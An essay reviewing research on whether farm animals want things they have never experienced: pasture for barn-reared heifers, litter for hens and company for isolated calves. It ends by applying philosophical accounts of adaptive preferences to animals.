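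Feed affects where cows spend their time. A cow eats a mixed ration about twice as fast as she can graze, and high-yielding cows struggle to eat enough grass to support their milk production. *The Welfare of Cattle in Different Housing Systems*, a 2025 review, gives typical feeding times of six to twelve hours a day on pasture and about four in barns. Charlton's higher-yielding cows spent more time indoors than the others, and the researchers thought the ration was a likely reason for the overall preference.

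*Effects of providing total mixed rations indoors and on pasture* (Charlton, Rutter and colleagues, 2011) describes a later experiment by the same group. The cows could now eat the ration in both places, and they spent 71% of their time at pasture. They had also had about five months of pasture before the test, while the cows in the earlier experiment had grown up indoors, and the later experiment ran from August to November instead of May to August. Because feed location, experience of pasture and season all differed, comparing the two experiments cannot show which of these mattered.

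In Motupalli's 2013 study, both groups could get the ration only indoors, yet the experienced cows spent more than 60% of their time at pasture, while the inexperienced cows hardly went out. In a separate experiment by Motupalli, published as *Pasture access increases dairy cow milk yield*, cows with the ration indoors spent 68.7% of their time at pasture. So indoor feed alone does not keep cows in. The cows' history better explains Charlton's 91.9%, and feed and rain probably added to it.

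Charlton's experiment suggests that a short exposure to pasture may not be enough. Motupalli reports that the cows lived on pasture for 20 hours a day for the two weeks before the test, or about 280 hours in total. They still did not go outside when they had the choice. Two weeks may be too short for adult cows, or cows introduced this late may need a reason to go out, such as feed in the field. They may also have formed a lasting preference for the barn. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but it is the strongest evidence for Motupalli's position on age.

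The other conditions matter less to this comparison, though they can matter a lot elsewhere. Motupalli found that cows spent 74% of the day at a pasture 38 metres away but only 29% at one 254 metres away, though distance made no difference at night. Here, the difference between 12 and 48 metres is probably too small to explain much. Time of day affects both kinds of test. Cows in several studies went out mostly at night, and cows at the weighted gate would push about 29 kg after the evening milking and 24 kg after the morning one.

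The gate experiment has weaknesses too. Von Keyserlingk and colleagues tested the cows with feed first and pasture afterwards, so the cows had more practice pushing the gate by the time it led outside. The researchers also had no gate that led to another ordinary pen. This matters because cattle sometimes work for things they could get without effort. *A Case for Eustress in Grazing Animals* describes cattle in bare pens that pushed a gate to get forage when plenty of the same forage was in an open feeder. The cows may have pushed the pasture gate as hard as they did partly because they were bored with the barn or interested in using the gate.

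The cows may have been pushing to get outdoors rather than to reach grass. Shewbridge Carter (2021) suggests that cows may want pasture because they need a comfortable place to lie. *Effect of a daily outdoor access on milk quality and behavior*, a 2025 study of Italian Simmental cows, starts from the idea that a paddock without grazing may offer similar benefits, since cows can walk, stand and lie down freely there. A barn with better beds might satisfy some of the same wants, so researchers who plan to give heifers experience of pasture should be clear about what the field offers that the barn does not.

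Neither headline claim holds in general. Cows reared indoors, with two weeks' recent experience of grass and a rich ration inside, spent almost all their time in the barn. Cows of unknown upbringing, after five days in the field, worked hard to leave a barn that contained fresh feed. For a farmer deciding about a barn-reared heifer, Charlton's result is the better guide to what the heifer will do at first, and Motupalli's retest is evidence that her preference could change.

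### How to run the exposure and the retest

An experiment that avoids these problems takes longer than most of the studies above. It starts with a short test of the inexperienced animals, to record what they do before they know the field. A group of experienced animals of the same age and breed should take every test in the same weeks. If both groups go out less in a wet week, the researcher can attribute the change to the weather.

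The animals then need experience of both options. In *Daytime summer access to pasture vs. free-stall barn in dairy cows*, researchers confined cows to the barn for two days, confined them to pasture for two days and gave them a free choice for two days, in random order, and repeated this four times over eight weeks. Those cows already had year-round experience of the outdoors, but the same schedule would suit cows new to pasture, because it ensures that even those that would not go out by choice spend time there, while keeping their experience of the barn recent. In *Dairy cow preference for different types of outdoor access*, cows spent 24 hours in each of two outdoor areas, a pasture and a sand pack, before they were offered the choice. One day is probably too little for heifers that have never stood on grass.

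Exposure can give a heifer that has spent 16 months in a barn a reasonable knowledge of the field, but it cannot make the field as familiar to her as the barn. If she is cold, wet and hungry during her first days outside, she may learn to avoid a field she would have liked in better conditions. She therefore needs shade or shelter, dry ground to lie on and enough to eat.

The researcher should provide the same feed in both places, as in that case study and Charlton's later experiment. Water, company and comfortable places to lie should also be as equal as possible, unless the test is about one of them.

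Cows new to pasture need time to learn to graze and to adjust to digesting grass. Motupalli cites estimates of three days to three weeks for the microbes in a cow's rumen, the first chamber of her stomach, to adapt to a new diet. Lopes and colleagues recommended 10 to 14 days of adaptation even for heifers that already behaved like experienced ones. Sheep with no experience of grazing were still improving after several weeks, and by ten weeks they ate much faster than they had at first. It is safer to begin the retest once the newcomers graze for about as long, and bite about as fast, as the experienced group than after a fixed number of days.

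During the retest, the researcher should record every animal's position every day and night. Motupalli filmed the heifers' comings and goings continuously but recorded their grazing on only four days of each ten-day test in 2012. The heifers mostly stayed in on those days, so the grazing figures may be too low. Daily records also protect against putting too much weight on an animal's first choice. In a 2026 experiment, *Growth performance, feeding behavior, serum biochemical, and meat quality traits*, lambs that had grazed the best pasture first chose their familiar forage over an unfamiliar, poorer one, but spent more of their time at the poorer one.

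Finally, before testing begins, the researcher needs to write down a rule for when to stop. Otherwise, they could choose the stopping point that supports the system they favour, ending on day ten while the heifers are still mostly indoors or continuing until they are mostly outside. For example, the rule could be to stop when the average share of time spent outside changes by less than 5 percentage points from one five-day block to the next. Motupalli's inexperienced heifers were gaining 1.6 points a day, or about 8 points between blocks, so the test would have continued.

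The same rule would have ended the 2013 test of the inexperienced cows, because their time outside was falling by less than a point a day. But these cows had spent under five hours outside, so the rule also needs a minimum time that each animal must spend in the field. It needs an upper limit as well, perhaps eight weeks, after which the researcher reports that the animals did not settle. These thresholds are a matter of judgement, and fixing them in advance matters more than the exact numbers.

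If the heifers settle indoors after all this, and the experienced group does not, the farmer has good evidence that the heifers prefer the barn, at least at that age and in that season. If they settle outside, a weighted gate can measure how strongly they prefer it, preferably with a second gate that leads to an ordinary pen. Testing again a few months later would show whether the preference lasts through a winter indoors, but not whether exposure revealed the preference or created it, which is partly a philosophical question.

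### The harm of taking pasture away again

Exposure can also leave a cow worse off if she comes to want pasture and then loses it. Rutter, one of Motupalli's supervisors, has asked whether cows that grow up with pasture and then spend long periods indoors might suffer more than cows that never knew it. Motupalli argues that the frustration probably does not outweigh the benefits, as long as cows get pasture when they want it most, such as on dry nights in mild weather. This is reasonable, but Motupalli did not measure how cows felt after losing access.

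The closest evidence is from mice. Latham and Mason (2010), in *Frustration and perseveration in stereotypic captive animals*, reared some mice in enriched cages and others in standard ones, then kept all of them in standard cages from three months old. The mice that had lost their enrichment developed far more stereotypic behaviour, meaning repeated movements with no obvious purpose, than mice that had lived in standard cages from birth. They also worked harder to get the enrichment back. Among the males that had lost it, levels of a stress hormone after the move predicted how much stereotypic behaviour they showed 30 days later.

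Latham and Mason stress that other scientists need to repeat these findings. They also note that in some experiments an enriched early life has protected animals against stereotypic behaviour after a move to barren housing. We don't know whether cows respond like these mice. A field differs from a barn much more than one mouse cage differs from another, so losing it could be worse. But cows also want pasture less at some times of year. Motupalli cites a Danish study in which cows spent most of the day outside in summer, about five hours a day between November and March, and no time outside when the ground was frozen. Cows therefore value pasture least when they are brought in for the winter and most in summer, which is when they would lose it if a six-week trial ended their access for good in June.

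Before starting the trial, a farmer or researcher should therefore decide what will happen after it. If the farm could never provide pasture, testing the whole herd risks making every cow want something she will never get. Testing a small group that can move to a grazing farm afterwards would provide most of the same information with less harm to the animals. If the farm could provide pasture for only part of the day, summer nights are the obvious time to offer it. If access to pasture has to end, the people responsible should keep watching the cows for pacing, repeated tongue movements or waiting at the closed gate, because no one has yet shown how much losing pasture harms them.

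## Whether animals want litter and companions they have never had

A heifer may need weeks on grass before anyone can tell whether she wants it. Hens raised on bare wire that have never touched litter, however, still squat, shake their wings and scratch as if tossing dust into their feathers. This sham dustbathing suggests that some wants do not depend on experience. The evidence is more mixed on whether calves and monkeys raised alone want company.

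### Four signs of a want that needs no experience

No single observation can prove that a want is independent of experience, but four together make a good case:

- The animal uses the resource properly the first time it meets it.
- It goes through the behaviour even when the resource is missing.
- It does more of the behaviour, or starts sooner, after a period without the chance.
- It will pay as much to reach the resource as experienced animals do.

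Each sign has a weakness. An animal may take to something new because it resembles something familiar. Performing the behaviour without the resource may satisfy the animal, in which case it does not need the resource. Deprivation also increases an animal's desire for things it has learned to like, so the third sign is most informative when the animal has never had the resource. In a motivation test, as in any repeated test, an inexperienced animal soon gains experience with the resource.

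An animal may want something it has never had without needing it. Widowski and Hemsworth, writing in *Canadian Poultry Magazine*, explain that scientists coined the term "behavioural need" for behaviour that may be important for hens to perform, so that they are frustrated or suffer if they cannot. A hen that has never seen litter might not miss it, even if she would know what to do with it as soon as she saw it.

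### Dustbathing in hens that have never had litter

*Why in earth?* (Olsson and Keeling, 2005) reviews the research on dustbathing in chickens and junglefowl, their wild ancestors. A hen with litter dustbathes about every other day. She scratches and rakes the litter with her bill, squats in it and works it into her raised feathers by shaking her wings, then flattens her feathers and rubs her sides on the ground. About 20 minutes after the first wing shake, she stands up and shakes the dust out. The dust removes stale oil from her feathers. After 32 days without litter, hens had oilier, less fluffy feathers, and the oil returned to its normal level once they had litter again.

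Chicks develop dustbathing whether or not they have anything to bathe in. At two to three months old, junglefowl reared on wire dustbathed with essentially the same movements as those reared with sand and grass. Dustbathing also developed in chicks of a featherless mutant strain, which were kept on wire and given sand for an hour a day. When researchers interrupted a chick's dustbath, it bathed more at the next opportunity. These chicks had no plumage to clean, so the urge to dustbathe cannot depend on the feel of cleaner feathers.

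Birds reared on wire still have the urge to dustbathe, though they may do it less and somewhat differently. In one experiment, chicks on wire had shorter dustbaths and never rubbed their sides. In another, birds that spent their first weeks without litter dustbathed less as adults than birds reared on sand or straw.

It is harder to show that hens reared without litter recognise it. In *The role of perception in the causation of dustbathing behaviour*, Petherick, Seawright and colleagues (1995) reared pullets (young hens) with or without peat for eight weeks, then moved them to individual wire cages. At 12 weeks, they gave each bird an hour with peat either under the cage, where she could only see it, in front of the cage, where she could peck at it, or inside the cage.

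Almost all the birds, whether reared on peat or on wire, dustbathed on the wire floor when there was peat beneath it. When the peat was inside the cage, the peat-reared birds almost always dustbathed, but the wire-reared birds seldom did. Petherick and colleagues concluded that fowl are predisposed from hatching to recognise a suitable material.

The wire-reared birds ignored peat in a tray inside the cage but responded to peat under the cage, where they could not use it. Olsson and Keeling suggest that these birds had come to associate dustbathing with the dust and droppings that collect under a cage, so peat in the same place looked familiar. Wariness could also explain part of the result, since the birds had only an hour to get used to a strange tray in their cage. The experiment supports an inborn response to dusty things, but the birds seem to have learned from experience where to expect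 them.

Given more time, hens with no experience of litter choose well. Researchers offered adult hens sand, peat and wood shavings together. In *The significance of fowls' bathing in dust*, Van Liere (1992) reports that the inexperienced hens switched between litters at first but eventually preferred peat first and sand second. According to Olsson and Keeling, their preference for peat took about a week to settle. Most hens that already knew sand kept choosing it. Peat leaves feathers fluffier and less oily than sand does, so the inexperienced hens ended up with the better material, and habit may have kept the experienced ones from choosing it.

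Chicks can also become attached to a poor substitute. In an experiment that Olsson and Keeling describe, chicks that had only had loose feathers to bathe in still bathed mostly in feathers when first offered sand as well, but they shifted to the sand over three sessions. Some birds adapt less readily. Of 11 wire-reared chicks given peat, sand and chicken feed at 17 or 18 days old, five did not dustbathe in any of them.

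### Whether going without litter makes hens want it more

Hens that have gone without litter use it eagerly when they get it back. In an early experiment, hens spent between 24 and 101 hours without litter, and the longer they had waited, the sooner they began to dustbathe. Colson, Arnould and Michel (2007), in *Motivation to dust-bathe of laying hens housed in cages and in aviaries*, tested a much longer wait. All their hens grew up with litter. At 17 weeks some moved to wire cages and the rest to aviaries, which are barns with several levels and litter. Between 36 and 43 weeks later, the researchers put hens from each system into small arenas in groups of four, covered the floor with sawdust and watched for five hours. More of the caged hens dustbathed, and they started sooner and bathed longer and more often.

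Some of the gap may have other causes. The aviary hens had moved from a large space to a small one, probably knew one another less well than hens from the same cage did, and were used to having nest boxes. Colson and colleagues acknowledge these problems but think the lack of litter caused most of the difference. Since all the hens had known litter when they were young, the experiment shows that hens still want litter after most of a year in a cage, but not whether hens that have never had litter would want it.

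Chicks provide better evidence that animals can want litter they have never had. Olsson and Keeling report that junglefowl chicks dustbathed more the longer they had waited for their first contact with dust, and did so as early as eight days after hatching. The urge therefore seems to build up in birds that have never been able to satisfy it. Hens show the same increase after researchers remove the gland that produces feather oil, so a build-up of oil is not the whole cause.

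### Whether sham dustbathing is enough

Sham dustbathing could be a sign that a hen lacks something, or it could be a good enough replacement for dustbathing in litter. Van Liere and Wiepkema found some support for the second possibility. When they stopped hens from sham dustbathing for three weeks at a time, the hens did more of it afterwards, so it probably has some value for them.

Sham dustbathing does not seem to make hens want litter any less. In *Why do hens sham dustbathe when they have litter?*, Olsson, Keeling and Duncan (2002) let litter-deprived hens dustbathe, sham dustbathe or do neither, and then gave all of them litter. The hens that could sham dustbathe bathed in the litter no less than the others, but very few of them had done so, so this was a weak test of whether sham dustbathing reduces the desire for litter. Lindberg had earlier moved hens from wire to litter either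 four or 24 hours after a sham dustbath. The hens dustbathed in the litter after either interval, which is better evidence that sham dustbathing had not satisfied them.

In *The influence of losing or gaining access to peat*, Wichman and Keeling (2009) looked at the dustbaths themselves. They raised 48 chicks in pens of four. Half the pens had a box of peat, and the rest had the same box with a sheet of corrugated paper instead. When the chicks were between five and seven weeks old, the researchers regrouped them so that some gained peat, some lost it and the others had the same access as before. They filmed the birds for six days and again about ten weeks later.

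Birds that had just gained peat bathed soonest, and those that had just lost it waited about a day longer than the others. All the groups had a similar number of dustbaths, but birds without peat spent less of their bathing time rubbing their sides, and their baths varied much more in length. Wichman and Keeling think this is because a bird on paper does not feel loose material in its feathers, so it may give up early or keep restarting the sequence. They suggest that this irregular pattern is a sign of frustration, but want other measures to confirm it.

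How the birds were reared affected their bathing less than whether they had peat at the time. By the second filming, birds that had gained peat bathed much like birds that had always had it. Birds that had lost peat still spent more of each bath lying motionless than birds that had gained it.

This recovery may have been easier than it would be for hens from commercial cages, because the birds were young when they switched and paper on a solid surface may feel more like litter than wire does. Another team kept chicks on wire until five weeks of age, then gave them straw and sand. At 40 weeks, these birds still dustbathed less than litter-reared birds. Illness reduced the number of birds Wichman and Keeling could observe from 41 to 35.

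Some hens keep dustbathing on bare floor when litter is available. In the experiment by Olsson, Keeling and Duncan, 6 of 26 deprived hens did so after the researchers put litter in a different part of the pen than the hens were used to. Hens in furnished cages, which have perches, a nest and a dustbath, often bathe on the wire floor instead of in the dustbath. Lindberg and Nicol found that about two-thirds of dustbathing bouts in such cages took place on the wire.

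Habit and poor provision are both more likely explanations for this than indifference to litter. Colson and colleagues cite a French thesis whose author found the dust boxes in furnished cages empty most of the time. Wichman and Keeling argue that when hens bathe on the wire in these cages, the litter is either not good enough or too hard to reach. It makes sense to check for both problems, and for empty boxes, before concluding that hens do not want litter.

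### How hard hens work for litter

An earlier paper, *Hens are motivated to dustbathe in peat* (Wichman and Keeling, 2008), tested whether hens that had never had litter would work as hard for it as hens that had. The 28 adult hens had grown up with peat always, never, only early in rearing or only late. The researchers took peat away from all of them and then, every fifth day, let each hen try to push through a door to reach some. The door got harder to open each time, and a hen left the experiment when she could no longer get through. The four groups did not differ in the weight they pushed. Wichman and Keeling concluded that sham dustbathing does not satisfy hens, even those that have never known anything else.

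With about seven hens in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The inexperienced hens also found peat every time they got through the door, so they already knew it when the door became heavy. The result therefore shows that a few visits are enough to make a hen want peat as much as a hen reared on it does. Still, these hens differed strikingly from the cows in Charlton's first experiment, which stayed in the barn even after two weeks on pasture.

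Other researchers have found much less willingness to work for litter, as the experiments that Olsson and Keeling review show.

| Cost to the hen | Result |
|---|---|
| Pecking a key to reach litter | No more work than for a bare wooden floor |
| Breaking a light beam to reach litter | Hens worked for litter |
| Standing in wind from a fan | More time on sand than on wire, but wind reduced both to a similar extent |
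| Giving up food | Hungry hens chose food |
| Pecking a key that moved the hen's cage over litter | Hens worked for peat, sand and wood shavings |

The results disagree partly because some tests required hens to learn an awkward association. Dawkins and Beardsley, who ran the first two experiments in the table, thought the hens had failed to associate pecking a key with bathing. Widowski and Duncan suggested that hens work harder when they can see the litter. Some tests also gave hens access to litter for only a few minutes, which is too short for a full dustbath, and being interrupted may be unpleasant enough to make the litter less valuable to them. The experiment in which hungry hens chose food shows only that hens value food more than litter when they are hungry.

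Hens peck and scratch in litter as well as dustbathe in it, so a hen that works for litter may want to forage. Olsson and Keeling note that no one had properly tested whether hens have a distinct motivation to dustbathe. This uncertainty affects how we should describe what the hen wants, but it matters much less for whether to provide litter, since litter allows both activities.

### Pleasure or relief from suffering

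Even if hens that have never had litter want it, they may not suffer without it. Widowski and Duncan (2000), in *Working for a dustbath*, measured how much weight ten hens would push to reach peat, once while they lived in a cage without litter and once while they lived in a pen with a dustbath. On average, the hens pushed 860 g when deprived and 682.5 g when not. Six pushed more when deprived, three pushed more when they had litter at home, and one pushed the same. The overall difference did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. The clearest effect was that more of the hens' visits to the peat ended in a dustbath when they were deprived.

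Hens deprived of litter did not consistently push harder to reach it. Widowski and Duncan argue that this is hard to reconcile with a need to dustbathe that builds up until the hen suffers, because such a need should have made the deprived hens push harder. They favour an "opportunity" model, in which a hen enjoys dustbathing when she has the chance but is not distressed when she does not.

With only ten hens, however, the experiment is weak evidence for or against a need. The average moved in the direction expected if there were a need, and the three exceptions could reflect ordinary day-to-day variation. The hens also lived in a cage in one condition and a pen in the other, so more than the litter changed. Later writers have sometimes presented the result as firmer than it was. *Answer Q2E Poultry SFA 2022 008*, an expert answer on poultry, cites it simply as a case of deprived hens pushing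 heavier weights to reach litter.

Olsson and Keeling think the answer is probably somewhere between the two models. A hen that has recently bathed may start again if someone gives her fresh peat, which suggests that she is responding to an opportunity. But if she goes without it for long enough, she will bathe on a bare floor, which seems more like a need. This isn't conclusive, because hens on wire usually bathe next to the feed trough and may be responding to the feed as if it were dust.

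Measurements of stress hormones are also inconclusive. Vestergaard and colleagues kept some hens on sand and others on wire for almost three years, and the two groups had similar hormone levels. When the researchers then swapped the groups, levels rose in the hens moved from sand to wire. The evidence that losing litter stresses hens is therefore stronger than the evidence that never having had it does, although moving to a wire floor may be unpleasant for other reasons.

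The two models differ less than they seem to for someone deciding whether to provide litter, because under both, a hen that has never had litter stands to gain from it. They differ on how bad it is to leave her without it.

### Company for calves raised alone

About 75% of dairy calves in the United States and 60% in Europe are housed individually before weaning, according to *Calves are socially motivated* (Ede, Weary and von Keyserlingk, 2022). The researchers tested ten bull calves, about five days old on average, that had been living in individual pens.

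Each calf lived in a pen with a see-through gate on either side. One gate led to another calf and the other to an identical empty pen. When a calf pushed through, it stayed there until the next milk feeding, and the researchers then made that gate a little heavier. A coin toss decided which side the companion would be on. Over 15 days, eight of the ten calves pushed more weight to reach the companion, one pushed more to reach the empty pen and one pushed the same weight for both. The average difference was 1 kg.

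The calves therefore wanted company, but the evidence is weaker than it is for hens and litter. The companion had no effect on which pen a calf entered first, so there was no initial sign of recognition. The preference emerged over days in which the calves spent hours at a time with another calf. The researchers also measured how often the calves pushed each gate, but because a gate got heavier only after a calf had pushed it, the number of pushes and the heaviest weight are nearly the same measurement. All the calves also sometimes pushed for the empty pen, perhaps from curiosity or because they could not always tell which side the companion was on.

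The experiment may also have underestimated how much the calves wanted company. They could touch the companion through gaps around the gate without opening it. Most also reached their heaviest weight on one of the last two days, so they might have pushed more if the experiment had continued. In an earlier experiment, older calves pressed a panel for three minutes with another calf. As the number of presses required rose, they gave up full contact less readily than contact through metal bars, so calves that can already touch noses still seem to want more contact.

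Growing up alone changes how calves behave with others. *The effect of contact with conspecifics and humans on calves' behaviour* describes an experiment with 64 calves that lived alone or in pairs. A person regularly stroked and talked to half of them. In their home pens, the calves living alone made more contact with their neighbours than the paired calves did, which suggests they were looking for company. But in a Y-shaped maze with a calf at the end of one arm and a man at the end of the other, they spent less time near the calf than the paired calves did.

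A calf raised alone may seek company at home and still be less drawn to a strange calf in an unfamiliar place. Isolated calves given extra human contact interacted more with a man when researchers put them in an arena with him, but this contact did not make up for the lack of other calves.

According to *Effects of Social Housing on Dairy Calf Social Bonding*, when farmers later move calves into a larger group, those reared in pairs or groups groom each other and play more than those reared alone. A calf that hangs back may want company but not know how to interact with other calves, which is another example of the missing-skill problem.

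Experience can also strengthen an adult animal's desire for a companion. Wenker and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of cow-calf contact on cow motivation to reunite with their calf*, measured how much weight cows would push to reach their own calves. Cows whose calves had suckled from them at night pushed 45.8 kg on average. Cows that had spent the nights with their calves without suckling them pushed 24.3 kg, about the same as the 21.6 kg pushed by cows that saw their calves only during the test. The suckled cows may have been more attached to their calves, or they may have been used to the calf emptying the udder. But most of the separated cows still pushed, so the desire to reach the calf did not depend entirely on suckling or nights together.

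### Monkeys raised alone or by another species

Longer isolation seems to do more damage. In *Love in Infant Monkeys*, Harlow (1959) kept four infant monkeys from physical contact with other monkeys or a dummy mother for about eight months, then gave them two dummies, one covered in cloth and one made of wire. When tested in an open space, they got far less reassurance from the cloth dummy than other infants did. The sample was tiny and the test used dummies rather than live companions, but the result suggests that a social want can weaken if nothing satisfies it early in life, or that the animal can lose the ability to take comfort from company.

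Early contact can also lead an animal to prefer the company of another species. Sackett, Porter and Holmes reported in 1965 that rhesus monkeys' choices between a human and another monkey depended on their contact in the first month of life, and that monkeys handled by people were more inclined to go to the human. A monkey reared by people might therefore appear uninterested in other monkeys, but choosing a person first does not show that it is. It may still want other monkeys and may be miserable without them.

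Experiments with pictures suggest that rearing can only partly change these preferences. When Japanese and rhesus monkeys could press a lever to look at pictures of either species, both preferred pictures of rhesus monkeys, whatever their social experience. A Japanese monkey infant with a rhesus foster mother did too, but rhesus infants reared by Japanese monkeys showed no clear preference. Fostering may have weakened a preference the rhesus infants would otherwise have had for their own species, but it did not make them prefer the foster species. Preferring to look at pictures of a species also does not show that a monkey wants to live with that species.

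Animals can lack interest in company for reasons other than rearing. In *Social reward among juvenile mice*, Panksepp and Lahvis (2007) housed young mice alternately with littermates and alone for ten days, with different bedding in each cage. Each mouse then chose between the two kinds of bedding with no other mice around. Mice of three inbred strains preferred the bedding they associated with company, but mice of a fourth strain, BALB/cJ, responded much less. The difference remained when mothers of one strain raised pups of another.

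These mice show that genes can affect how much animals with the same upbringing value company, which is another reason to compare only animals of the same breed or strain. Because all the mice lived with their mothers and littermates for their first three weeks, the results don't show the effects of isolation.

### How far the two cases differ

Dustbathing shows all four signs, though the evidence for recognition at first sight is the weakest. Hens go through the movements without litter, bathe more the longer they have waited for their first dust, and work as hard for peat after a few visits as hens that have always had it. The desire for company shows the signs less clearly. Calves reared alone will work for a companion, but there was no evidence that they picked the companion out at once. Ede and colleagues also found no increase over the 15 days in how often the calves pushed, though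 they mention earlier research in which calves' motivation to play with others built up over time.

Part of the difference between litter and companions probably comes from what the animal has to do with them. Dust works its way into a hen's feathers even if she bathes clumsily. Another calf may walk off, butt or want to play, and a calf needs skills it learns from other calves to get anything good from the encounter. Bad first meetings could then put an isolated animal off company it might have come to enjoy. These experiments did not establish whether isolated animals had lost the desire for company or lacked the skills to enjoy it, so either could explain the behavior of Harlow's monkeys and the calves in the maze.

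This affects how much a keeper can conclude from a refusal. If a hen ignores a dustbath, the most likely reasons are that the box is empty, that it is badly placed, or that she is keeping to an old habit. Her keeper can reasonably go on providing litter while checking each of these. If a calf raised alone keeps away from a new companion, the keeper cannot tell from a few days of watching whether it dislikes company or does not yet know how to behave. The keeper could try a calm calf of similar age, with room for either of them to move away, and allow several weeks. Even that may not be enough for a calf that has spent eight months alone. Housing calves together from the start is the simplest way to avoid the uncertainty.

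## What the debate on human adaptive preferences offers for animals

Experiments can show a farmer how a heifer's upbringing affected her choice of the barn and whether a summer on grass changes that choice, but not whether a choice with that history should count for less. Philosophers have argued over the same question about people since the early 1980s, when Elster introduced the idea of adaptive preferences, and have proposed several tests for deciding when to discount what someone wants. These tests often give conflicting results, and some work only for a subject who can reflect or speak.

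A human case makes the disagreements easier to see. Suppose a woman has always lived in a household that serves the men first. She eats what is left, which is too little to keep her healthy, and says she does not want more.

### Tests for discounting a person's preference

Elster looks at how a preference came about. In *Sour grapes*, he points out that a utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the fox from the grapes, since the fox thinks they are sour. But the fox thinks so only because he is convinced he will never get them, so it is hard to use his opinion to justify keeping them from him.

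Elster is troubled that the fox's desires changed to fit its circumstances without the fox noticing. Deliberately reshaping one's own desires, which Elster calls character planning, can be rational. Stoics and Buddhists do it, and one of the quotations at the head of Elster's chapter is the Alcoholics Anonymous prayer for the serenity to accept what one cannot change. On this test, we would ask whether the woman used to want more food and stopped without noticing, or decided to want less, perhaps as a religious discipline.

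The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum focus on deprivation. Someone who has had very little for a long time may want very little, so her satisfied desires can hide how badly off she is. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) argues that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy. She proposes using a list of central capabilities instead, meaning the things a person should be able to do and be. She accepts that the list includes many things that women over the ages have not wanted for themselves. She tries to limit the paternalism in this by making capability the goal, so that a woman must be able to eat enough but should not be made to eat.

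Nussbaum does not object to every adjustment to circumstances. A short man who gives up hope of playing professional basketball has adapted, and he has probably lost little by it. A woman who stops wanting enough food has also adapted, but she cannot do without it. Whether Nussbaum objects therefore depends on what the preference is for, so anyone applying her test must have a way to tell which things people need.

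The philosopher Serene Khader combines several of these concerns in her definition of an adaptive preference. According to a review of her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, such a preference is inconsistent with basic flourishing, was formed in conditions that do not support flourishing, and is one we believe the person might change if she examined it and experienced better conditions. Khader does not think such preferences must be irrational or unconscious, and she avoids saying that bad conditions caused them because she does not want to portray people as mere victims. The woman's small appetite probably meets all three criteria. Khader thinks anyone who wants to help the woman should work out with her what a flourishing life would be, starting from a deliberately vague idea of it.

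The reviewer asks why Khader counts some reasonable choices as adaptive preferences. If the woman eats little only to avoid a quarrel, she may want food as much as anyone does, and the problem is her options. Changing the household would solve it without anyone having to change her mind.

Bruckner defends many adaptive preferences as rational. He presumes that people's ordinary preferences give them some reason to act, and he uses the person's own appraisal of an adaptive preference to decide whether it is worthwhile. If the woman still endorses her small meals after thinking it over, that counts strongly in their favour. It is hard to say how much thinking to require. Bruckner acknowledges that people can endorse irrational things on reflection, but requiring full critical reflection with all the relevant information would be too demanding. Critics also object that someone who aims very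 low to avoid frustration may waste her life, even if she approves of her modest aims.

Another philosopher, Dale Dorsey, thinks the focus on adaptation is a mistake, because the fact that a preference is adaptive does not explain what is wrong with it. Most people like the food they grew up with, for example, and this is harmless. The woman's preference is a problem because she is malnourished, and it would be just as much of a problem if she had been born with little interest in food.

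### Losing a want and never forming one

The sour-grapes explanation requires that an animal once wanted something, came to believe it was out of reach, and lost interest as a result. Elster's term "adaptive preference" also covers the barn-reared heifer's preference, but sour grapes does not explain her indifference to grass, because she has no frustration to relieve by deciding that grass is no good. The explanation could fit a cow that grazed when she was young, moved into year-round housing, and then stopped caring about the field.

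It is not clear that many animals respond to loss in this way. In three studies, animals went on wanting what they had lost, and often wanted it more. Latham and Mason's mice worked harder for the enrichment they had lost, the hens that Colson and colleagues moved to wire were eager to dustbathe months later, and Motupalli's experienced cows went back to grazing after a winter indoors.

The closest match to the fox may be the caged hens that Grigor describes, which gradually stopped stretching and flapping their wings. But their urge to do so may have been building up. So when an animal stops trying to reach something, its keeper has little reason to assume that it no longer wants it. The fox's change of mind also depends on his belief that he will never get the grapes, and we don't know whether a cow can form such a belief about a closed gate.

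If an animal has lost a want, an observer can compare its present choice with its earlier behaviour, which shows what it used to want. This comparison is not possible when the want may never have formed, as in a heifer that has never been outside. If she comes to like the field after six weeks of exposure, the exposure may have revealed a want she already had or created a new one.

Hens probably want litter before they ever experience it, and confinement denies them an outlet for that want. The longer chicks have gone without dust bathing, the more they bathe when they can, even if they have never touched dust before. The evidence on heifers fits two explanations. They could start life with a want for open ground that needs only a little encouragement, or they could learn to like grazing, much as people learn to like coffee.

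Neither Nussbaum's test nor Khader's depends on this history. Many of the women Nussbaum has in mind never wanted the things on her list, but she thinks they should be able to have them anyway. These tests can therefore cover the heifer, while the sour-grapes account is better suited to an animal whose housing has worsened.

### Applying the tests to a barn-reared heifer

Each of these philosophers was writing about people, and most of the tests use something that a heifer cannot provide.

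| Whose test | What the heifer cannot provide | What an observer can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Elster | Deliberate planning of her own desires | Whether she once wanted pasture, and whether the want faded after she lost access |
| Sen and Nussbaum | The critical reasoning that Nussbaum includes in her idea of choice | Whether life in the barn leaves her without something she needs |
| Khader | Scrutiny and discussion of her preference | Whether the preference changes after exposure to pasture |
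| Bruckner | Endorsement of her preference on reflection | The presumption that a preference counts unless there is a reason to discount it |
| Dorsey | Nothing, since his argument does not rely on reflection | The particular fault in the preference, such as fear, ignorance or harm |

Elster distinguishes preferences that adapt without the person noticing from those a person deliberately shapes, which he calls character planning. We cannot use this distinction to decide which animal preferences to discount, because as far as anyone knows, animals such as cows do not deliberately shape their desires. If we discounted every preference formed without reflection, we would also have to discount a pasture-reared cow's liking for grass.

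For Sen and Nussbaum, the question is whether pasture is a basic need, like food, or a luxury, like basketball. Research linking pasture access to less lameness and mastitis suggests that it is more than a luxury. But if a very good barn kept cows just as healthy, the health argument would be weaker, and defenders of pasture would have to argue that cattle need grazing for its own sake. Nussbaum calls some captive animals' preferences deformed, which leads to the argument about species norms.

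Making capability the goal also works differently for a heifer than for a person. A person who can eat and decides to fast is using a capability, but a heifer who stays in the barn because she has never learned to graze doesn't yet have the capability to graze, even with the gate open. A farmer following Nussbaum would have to teach her to graze before treating her refusal as a choice.

Khader's test is useful for animals because half of her third condition can be checked by experiment. A farmer can give a heifer experience of better conditions and see whether her preference changes, as it did in Motupalli's indoor-reared heifers after part of a summer on grass. The other half, persuasion by argument, is not possible with animals.

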